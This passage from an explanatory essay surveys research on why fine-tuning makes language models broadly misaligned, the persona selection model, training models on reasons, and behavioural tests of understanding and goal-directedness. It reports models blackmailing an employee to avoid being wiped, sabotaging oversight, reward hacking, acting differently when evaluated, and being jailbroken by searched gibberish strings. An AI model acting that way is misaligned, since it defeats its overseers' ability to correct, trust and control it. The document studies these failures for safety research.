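Lost safety training can't be the whole reason fine-tuning makes models broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested whether any careless fine-tuning wears away safety training and exposes harmful tendencies underneath, using a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, much like the ordinary version.

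Hostility might also have passed from one model to another through the text. The wrong answers came from a model instructed to give them, and its wording might have carried traces of its attitude. So Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which gives the model a score but no text to copy. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and misalignment grew as training went on. Some of the resulting models' written reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". A score can't convey much about how to act like a villain, so the model probably already had a pattern for it.

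Bad behavior learned on one task does not always spread to everything a model does. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, but they did not become broadly malicious. Training on 200 harmless examples was also enough to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

### The persona selection model

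Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation of such results. All three work at Anthropic, and Olah is the researcher who spoke at the launch of Leo's encyclical. Their theory goes as follows:

1. To predict text by and about people, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and fictional AIs.
2. When it then sees a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", it has many hypotheses about what sort of character the Assistant is.
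3. Each example in post-training acts as evidence. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that answer gain weight, and the others lose it.
4. The result is a narrower range of possible Assistants. The conversation itself narrows the range further.
5. To predict what the system will do, one should ask what this character would do.

Bayes' rule shows how the third step could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose that before fine-tuning the network gives a 95% probability to a conscientious Assistant, 4% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that the conscientious character would include an unrequested security hole in 0.1% of its programs, the careless one in 5% and the malicious one in 50%. After one training example with such a hole, multiplying and rescaling gives probabilities of 12%, 25% and 63%. After a second, the malicious character's probability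 is 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have supplied it about equally often, and the probabilities would hardly have changed.

These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. Many well-meaning programmers write insecure code. If the careless character also had a 50% chance of leaving a security hole, its probability after one example would be 77%, against 19% for the malicious character, and that four-to-one ratio would stay the same through all 6,000 examples. The theory would then have predicted a sloppy but friendly model. A sceptic can fairly say that the theory would have explained either outcome. Its defenders can reply that the holes in Betley's examples were put in for no apparent reason, which doesn't look like ordinary carelessness. However, nobody measured the relevant probabilities in advance.

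Other experiments by Betley's group are harder to explain as such an adjustment. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. A list of old bird names contains nothing about the number of states, but a 19th-century writer would have known both. They trained another model to talk like the good Terminator of the second film. When a prompt set the year to 1984, when the first film takes place, the model behaved like the evil Terminator of that film.

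Marks and colleagues do not claim that the basic idea is original. In a 2022 essay called "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to the laws of physics and its characters to the things that happen under those laws. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two co-authors proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On their account, a chatbot that says it fears being switched off is producing what its character would say. An observer can therefore describe the character in ordinary psychological words without saying that the network is afraid.

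Under this theory, a system could imitate a character and pursue a goal in the same act, so Leo's phrase "merely imitate" would not settle whether it has goals. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. In their example, the model had David write a lukewarm reference. David's aim affects only the story. But if the character is the booking agent from York, whose words become clicks on a real ticket site, imitating it well means looking elsewhere when the £31 fare sells out.

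Some lapses also make more sense as imitation of a person than as pursuit of reward. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. No obvious training reward would have encouraged this promise.

### Learning from descriptions

If fine-tuning works by supplying evidence about a character, training on a description of the character should also change how the model behaves. Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested this in 2023, before the theory had its present name. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of Pangolin answering anyone. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

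The model used a fact stated about Pangolin as an instruction for playing that character. A model that copied only surface outputs would have learned to write English sentences about Pangolin instead. In a similar later experiment, Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added the hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

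Descriptions can also change what a model learns from examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in a research programme run by Anthropic. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to a concern for affordability. The first copy went on to favour pro-American positions in politics, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. Because the cheese examples were identical, they can't account for the difference. According to The Decoder, the documents had this effect only if they presented the preference as a consequence of the value, not if they just mentioned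 the two together.

### Teaching reasons

Anthropic has used the same approach on its own models. In one earlier test, set in a fictional company, an AI agent read in the company's emails that an employee was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed the employee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training out such behavior. It measured how often the model misbehaved on average across three fictional tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

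| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

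Training on roughly 10,000 demonstrations of the right behaviour in nearly the right situation had only a small effect. Training on conversations in which the AI gave advice worked far better, although the AI never faced a dilemma or used a tool in them. This fits the persona selection model, in which training examples serve as evidence about the Assistant's character. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in about four cases out of five, so another refusal to blackmail someone is only weak evidence about that character. A careful explanation of why blackmail is wrong is stronger evidence.

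Another possible explanation is that the model picked up a way of reasoning that leads to better decisions wherever it is used, without acquiring a character. The quality of the advice also mattered a lot. In the last preparation step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

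Other results point more directly to characters. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a random name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that under another name the model falls back on what it learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, none of them written with blackmail in mind. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training targeted harmlessness and might have helped anyway. Li and colleagues trained two open models on documents that explained the models' intended values, and misbehaviour in similar shutdown scenarios fell from 54% to 7% in one and from 68% to 5% in the other. They did not try reinforcement learning afterwards.

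### Mistakes that no character would make

If the Assistant is modelled on people, it should make the kinds of mistakes people make. But language models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", while solving mathematics problems that most adults could not attempt. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes seem to contradict their theory. They compare them to a character in a novel saying that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. The line would count against the view that the author was portraying someone only if it served another purpose, such as sending a coded message.

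This explanation is reasonable, but it could explain away almost any odd behaviour unless it also makes predictions. If a mistake comes from a gap in the network's knowledge, the network should make it whichever character it plays, and the mistake should disappear as networks improve, even if the Assistant's personality stays the same. Miscounting letters plausibly fits this pattern, because a network reads tokens rather than letters in every role.

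Self-contradiction is harder to explain in this way. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it correctly concluded in its reasoning that it was. Yet it began its answer with "No" and called the equation incorrect, then immediately apologised and confirmed it. Ignorance can't be the cause, since the model had already worked out the right answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network held conflicting beliefs about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it tends to answer "No" to what look like trick questions. They suggest the network failed to combine these beliefs, like an actor given inconsistent stage directions.

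They also report that the model has a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. That bias alone seems enough to produce the same muddle, and a habit of starting answers with a particular word is the kind of surface-level explanation that the theory was supposed to replace. One could check by having the model play a cheerful schoolteacher or a pirate. If it still favoured "No", the bias would not belong to the Assistant character.

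Some strings of gibberish also make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Researchers find these strings by automated search, usually for one that makes the reply open with something like "Sure". Marks and colleagues point out that a consistent character would keep complying after that opening. This explains the rest of the reply but not the opening itself, which they attribute to faults in the network that distort its portrayal of the Assistant. In both cases, something other than the Assistant's character determined how the answer began.

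### The character or the network

Marks and colleagues regard how much of a system's behavior the Assistant explains as an open question. This question matters most for agency, by which they mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred result.

On one extreme view, all agency belongs to the character. The network is like an operating system running a simulation with a person inside, and it does not use that person for its own ends. On the opposite view, the network is itself an agent and only plays the role of the Assistant. People who hold this view often call the network a shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Its aims might be nothing like a person's, and in unusual circumstances it could stop playing the Assistant.

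Marks and colleagues also describe possibilities in between. A network rewarded for keeping users talking might learn to switch between characters until one held a particular user's attention. None of the characters would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would behave as if it wanted to. Deception could arise in the same way. A network trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might learn to play a liar, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject came up, so that no character lied.

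The best argument for locating agency in the character is that adapting existing abilities is easier than building a second kind of agency. By the end of pretraining, a network can already simulate people who pursue all sorts of aims, and post-training trains it to produce conversations that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have had. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. But AlphaGo Zero learned to win at Go without any people to imitate, so reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from nothing. The argument therefore weakens as a language model undergoes more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their theory predicted behaviour at least as well in 2025, when developers considerably expanded post-training, but they did not measure this.

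In one test, the model had to complete a user's message, so the Assistant was not supposed to be speaking. The user says they will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant will work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, whereas the same model before post-training typically gave each outcome about 50%.

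So the Assistant's preferences affected another speaker's words. This counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view, in which the network neutrally predicts every speaker. It is less clear which view the result supports, and Marks and colleagues accept that three explanations would fit. The network may have acquired the preferences itself, it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant prefers, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters.

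Other text by the same family of models gives little sign of a shoggoth, an agent behind the characters. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a data file and completed the file. Better evidence for a shoggoth would be a system that steadily pursued something none of its characters could plausibly want. o3's tendency to follow whatever it believed the grader rewards comes closer to this than the coin toss does, but a humanlike character could behave the same way, since some students also study the examiner instead of the subject.

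### Why character training often stays narrow

The persona selection model suggests that developers should be able to give a system a good character and expect good behaviour in situations they didn't anticipate. Anthropic's experience has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), one of the three people who proposed the model, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

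*Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas like those in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received broader training.

If models learned only outputs, we would expect training to have narrow effects, so a theory that they learn characters needs to predict when narrow effects will occur. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default character, which influences its behaviour everywhere, and local ones that appear only under particular instructions. The effects of training should spread beyond the instruction used in training if it changes the default character, but not if it changes a local one. They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, including flattering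 the user and mentioning goblins, under 15 different standing instructions, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Before each run, they measured how far the instruction moved the model's activations from their usual state.

The further the instruction moved the activations, the more the behaviour stayed tied to that instruction, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Zhao and colleagues also found that flattery learned under a "playful" instruction was 26 percentage points more common under that instruction than under others. When they first trained the playful character to answer like the default one, the gap shrank to 5.6 points. Training it to resemble another character also reduced the gap, but by less.

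This supports the theory, because a measurement taken before training predicted what happened afterwards. It may also explain Lindsey's observation, if much character training changes only a local version of Claude, such as the one in ordinary chats, and not the one that operates a company's email. But a correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation, and one of 0.59 for about a third. Both models are also far smaller than Claude.

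The training method also matters. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly models learned a behaviour in the field they were trained on with how far it spread to other fields. The two were related in nearly the same way across models from different companies, and a model that learned to give bad advice more thoroughly also behaved worse in other fields. For unsafe behaviour, however, fine-tuning only the network's later layers weakened the link. The models still learned the narrow behaviour well but spread it less.

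If training examples were only evidence about a character, the same examples should support the same conclusion whichever layers a developer adjusts. Mukherjee and colleagues' result suggests that a network can fit one set of examples partly by changing a character and partly by changing something closer to its output, and that the training method affects how much each changes.

A model can also learn about a character without fully adopting it. After Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

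## Behavioural tests of understanding

A model that can play a character can also play an ordinary person chatting to a stranger. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that if people could not tell a machine from a human, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. The Vatican has objected that the test ignores how a machine arrives at its answers, and a careful recent run of the test gives this objection some support.

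### Passing for human

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, an online research platform. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Over 1,023 games, the judges picked the machine this often:

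| System | Persona in the prompt | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

The persona was a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, usually writes fewer than five words at a time and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The prompt also told the model not to pretend to know much about the world.

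These instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, but they can't have improved its understanding of any subject that much. GPT-4o did no better than Weizenbaum's ELIZA, although it can answer questions on law or chemistry that ELIZA could only repeat. Some judges judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

The judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness not knowing something that any AI would know was one of their more reliable clues that the witness was human, so a model that showed all its knowledge was more likely to lose. GPT-4.5 with the persona beat human witnesses in 73% of games, which would mean it understood more than they did if the test measured understanding.

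Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness. The best strategy for passing it is imitation in the strict sense, which a system could do with or without understanding. A more informative test needs questions that someone who copies would answer differently from someone who understands.

### An altered riddle

In an old riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of the three. When the farmer isn't with them, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution, which begins with taking the goat across, is in so many books and websites that a language model could reproduce it from memory.

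Now suppose that the goat wears a muzzle, and that this wolf eats cabbages as well as goats. The correct answer becomes:

1. Take the wolf across. The goat and the cabbage are safe together.
2. Return alone.
3. Take the goat across.
4. Bring the wolf back, because it would eat the goat.
5. Take the cabbage across.
6. Return alone.
7. Take the wolf across.

Different wrong answers would suggest different faults:

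- **The farmer takes the goat first.** The wolf eats the cabbage during the first crossing. This is the answer to the familiar riddle, so the model has probably reproduced it without applying the new rules.
- **The farmer takes the wolf, then the goat, and returns alone.** The model has used the new rule to choose the first passenger, but has lost track of who is on the far bank. That is a failure of planning or memory, and copying the old answer would not produce it.
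- **The farmer takes the wolf and the goat together.** Both versions forbid this, so the model has failed to keep to a rule that the change did not affect.
- **There is no solution.** The model may have noticed that the old answer fails, but not found another.

A model might also give the right seven crossings for the new riddle but say the reason is that the goat would otherwise eat the cabbage, which is true only in the old riddle.

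A single riddle proves little, but a tester can easily make variants. There are three pairs of passengers, and each pair can be safe or dangerous, which gives eight versions. The traditional solution leaves only the wolf and the cabbage alone together, so it works in the four versions where that pair is safe. A model that always gave the traditional solution, regardless of the rules, would therefore score 50%. If the tester asked for the shortest solution, the same model would be right in only one version of the eight, because three of those four can be solved in five crossings instead of seven. When every pair is dangerous, there is no solution, so a tester who marked "impossible" as wrong would penalise the correct answer.

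Even carefully written riddles can give misleading results. A model may answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as an unfamiliar notation for the moves or a limit on the length of the answer. Testers can deal with this by asking for the same thing in another format. A correct answer may also come from the training data, because developers collect text from the internet, where anyone can post an altered riddle and its solution. To deal with this, testers can write new items and keep them private.

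### Familiar tasks made unfamiliar

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for effects of the prediction objective in tasks with a fixed procedure. One task used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that "tea" becomes "grn". The procedure is the same whatever the message says, so someone who follows it letter by letter should decode an unlikely sentence as accurately as a likely one.

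GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of enciphered messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a system trained to predict probable text favours it even when the task has one exact answer. They also thought it remarkable that a word predictor could decode the cipher at all. Neither recall nor rule-following explains the result well, because a model that only recalled familiar sentences would have scored close to zero on the unlikely ones, and a model that applied the rule reliably would have shown no gap.

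When McCoy's group tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it did much better than earlier models, but it still did better when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. People have a similar bias, since they can read a smudged letter more easily when the sentence makes sense. But with a pencil and plenty of time, most people could avoid this bias by decoding the test's cipher one letter at a time.

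In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did the same with primary-school word problems. They turned the problems into templates in which names and numbers could vary, and found that models became less accurate when only the numbers changed. They also added irrelevant remarks, which reduced accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

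A model that subtracts the kiwis has probably learned that numbers in word problems are meant to be used. Schoolchildren learn that too, and some would make the same mistake. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan acknowledges that changes in framing can greatly affect what models do, but adds that framing also affects people and that newer models are harder to trick.

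Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest as measures of ability, since models have since proved new theorems. A model that does this could still be slightly more accurate when the answer is a likely sentence, but it could not prove new theorems by filling in school templates.

### Puzzles of rising difficulty

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested how far reasoning extends in models that write out long working before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the number of pieces grows. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which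 is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Someone who understands how to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks should be able to extend the method to eight. Claude 3.7 was almost perfect with five disks, but its accuracy fell close to zero from about eight. Near that point, the models wrote out less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Claude 3.7 also failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people that takes only 11 moves. The Apple team suspected that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web.

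The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. According to The Decoder, Lawsen meant it as a joke and it was full of errors. Marcus dismissed it on those grounds in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. However, two of its points did not depend on the errors, and Chan made both seriously after repeating part of the experiment.

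One criticism of the Apple team's Tower of Hanoi test concerns the length of the answers. Chan found that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 said the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct method, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working it out. The 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves and takes roughly 330,000 tokens, but the Apple team allowed only 64,000. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print this solution, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Many textbooks contain that program, so the result shows that the models knew the method, but not whether they understood it or recited it.

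Some of the river crossings were also impossible. In the Apple version, each actor has an agent, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is there too. With a boat that holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross. The Apple team had counted every failure on those puzzles against the models. The team later removed them, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks, and pointed out that the models already failed at sizes that were solvable and had short solutions.

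Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits can't explain the whole result.

In solvable river crossings, by contrast, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. This puzzle has a simple, repetitive solution in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back, 98 times, before the last two pairs cross. Five pairs with a boat for three were much harder for the model, so the number of pieces is a poor measure of how much thought a puzzle needs.

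Small slips alone could cause some of the collapse, as in the 50-step proof. At 99% accuracy per move, a model will finish five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks in about three of every 100,000. That would also explain why supplying the method made no difference.

But Apple's own figures do not fit a constant error rate. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that made an error about once in 40 moves would fail the five-disk puzzle more than half the time, but Claude 3.7 almost never failed it. The error rate rose as the puzzle grew, perhaps because the models stopped working through the moves, as Chan saw with nine disks.

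Later experiments separate knowing the method from carrying it out. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and records whether they choose a wrong move or choose a right one but misstate the resulting position. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also supplies the method. It numbers ten disks in a scrambled order so that a model can't recite a familiar list of moves, and asks for only the first 30 moves so that the model doesn't run out of room to answer.

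*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system divides the work into very small steps and gives each to a separate call to a language model. The models can clearly do each step, but the system's designers decided how to divide the task. Newer models working alone still have limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, describes a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes longer than a model can keep track of.

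This is good evidence that models are unreliable at long exact procedures. It is weaker evidence that they don't understand the procedures, because the models often stated the method correctly but failed to carry it out. The Apple team did not accept that stating a method or writing a program was enough to show understanding, and cited Searle's Chinese room to argue that someone can use a tool well without understanding the problem. Searle would have said the same about a model that wrote out all 1,023 moves correctly, so his argument gives no reason to prefer one test to the other.

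### Defining a concept and using it

Stating a method may not show understanding, so the next test is whether a model can use what it states. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it can pass the same exam without having the concept. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

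In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and recognised this when asked.

They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers asked it to do three things, and reported these failure rates:

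| Task | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 |

The first figure is twice the error rate. The researchers doubled it so that 1 would stand for pure guessing, since a model that guesses yes or no will be wrong half the time. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The other two figures are ordinary error rates.

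In a further test, a model wrote either an example of a concept or a non-example, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. On a scale of self-contradiction where 1 again means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Yet R1 failed the three tasks about as often as the other models. Its ideas about the concepts seem to have been stable but different from those of the people who marked the answers.

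Some of that difference may be reasonable disagreement. For the psychological biases, models classified 40 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which bias each post showed. A model can understand the sunk cost fallacy and still disagree with an expert about whether a particular post shows it. Rhyme raises another difficulty because it depends on sound, and the written tokens a model is trained on include definitions of rhyme but no sound.

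Mancoridis and colleagues read through the models' failures and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes, but they did not test this by giving the tasks to a comparison group of people. Their judgement is convincing for the ABAB poem. It is less so for tasks such as writing to strict formal rules, because many people can explain such rules but few can follow them well. All seven models also date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

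### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The models in that study could state a rule and failed to apply it. A system might also predict correctly without having the rule at all. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

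F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Newton's law also applies to falling apples, tides and comets, about which the shape of a planet's orbit tells us nothing directly.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a small network, built like a language model, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit, giving it the true force for 1% of the points. If the network had been relying on Newton's law, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces.

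The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then used software to search for the formula that best fit the network's answers for each of five samples of solar systems, and it found a different formula each time. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When a comparison model received the true masses and positions, the same software recovered Newton's law every time.

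The comparison was not quite fair, because a planet's mass could not be inferred from the orbits in the training data. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much larger sun. The researchers partly made up for this by supplying two true force values from each orbit in the test. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their movements, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

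A better defence of the network is that its training never required it to learn a force. Ellipses are enough to predict positions, just as the two-hour shortcut was enough to predict train times. The experiment therefore shows that excellent prediction does not guarantee knowledge of the underlying law, but it doesn't show that networks can't learn such laws when their training requires them.

In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but labelled the forces only as "outcomes". The missing values can be calculated from this data. In the sample prompt, multiplying each outcome by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives about 0.0212, so each missing value is 0.0212 divided by the squared distance. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although all three models had read about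 Newton and could have stated the law of gravity if asked.

The models appear to have knowledge that they can recite but not use. The test format was also awkward, because they had to produce 450 small numbers in one answer without being told that the numbers were forces. Telling them would have been a simple control. If they had then succeeded, the difficulty would have been in recognising the problem, not in applying the law.

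### Would people pass?

A failure should count against a model's understanding only if people who understand the subject can pass the same test under similar conditions. Most of these studies did not check whether they can. Few people would work out the force from a list of coordinates, and nobody concludes from this that they understand nothing about the solar system. Chan says he almost certainly could not write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without an error, and would write a program instead, as the models offered to do.

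Human results can also help show when a model's success is suspect. The Apple team compared results from two years of the AIME, the American competition on which DeepSeek measured R1-Zero's progress. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the newer problems were no harder, but the models did worse on them. A likely explanation is that the 2024 problems and their solutions were already in the training data.

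ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, avoids several of these difficulties. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by acting, and people have solved them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the errors of two models from 2026. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a false theory about timers and progress bars early on, and its opening moves were clicks based on that theory. In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

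GPT-5.5's list of famous games looks like a search through memory for something similar, which is also how many people begin an unfamiliar puzzle. A person who noticed the mirror effect would probably have tested it with the next few moves. GPT-5.5 stated the right idea but did not act on it, which its score alone would not show.

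## Behavioural tests of goals, beliefs and decisions

An agent that doesn't choose the cheapest train may be bad at searching, or it may not be trying to find it. A test of the agent's goals has to distinguish between these explanations.

### Does a model do as well as it can?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem by measuring a model's abilities separately. They defined

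goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks in a simulated world described in text. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure them, but each reading had a random error of around 10% of the block's height, and the instructions mentioned that repeated readings would help. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate which blocks it would have chosen if it had measured as accurately while building.

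Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.3 cm on average. If the model's measuring ability would allow an average of 16.8 cm and its towers average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is about 0.59. The tallest possible tower is 17 cm, but the formula uses 16.8 cm instead, so a model is not penalised for measurements it is unable to make.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building without them. Averaging sixteen readings per block would have reduced the typical error to a quarter of that from a single reading.

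In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not close the gap.

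A model with a low score may still have a goal, because the formula covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be pursuing a quick finish effectively. The method also assumes that models try their hardest on the small tasks. If they are careless there too, the method underestimates their abilities and makes them look more goal-directed than they are.

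Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept that this approach could handle some of their puzzle cases. In one, a stone sits in a maze with some cheese. The stone can't move, so doing nothing is the best it can do, and a careless definition would say it wants the cheese. In Everitt's formula, the stone's best result equals its random result, so its score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

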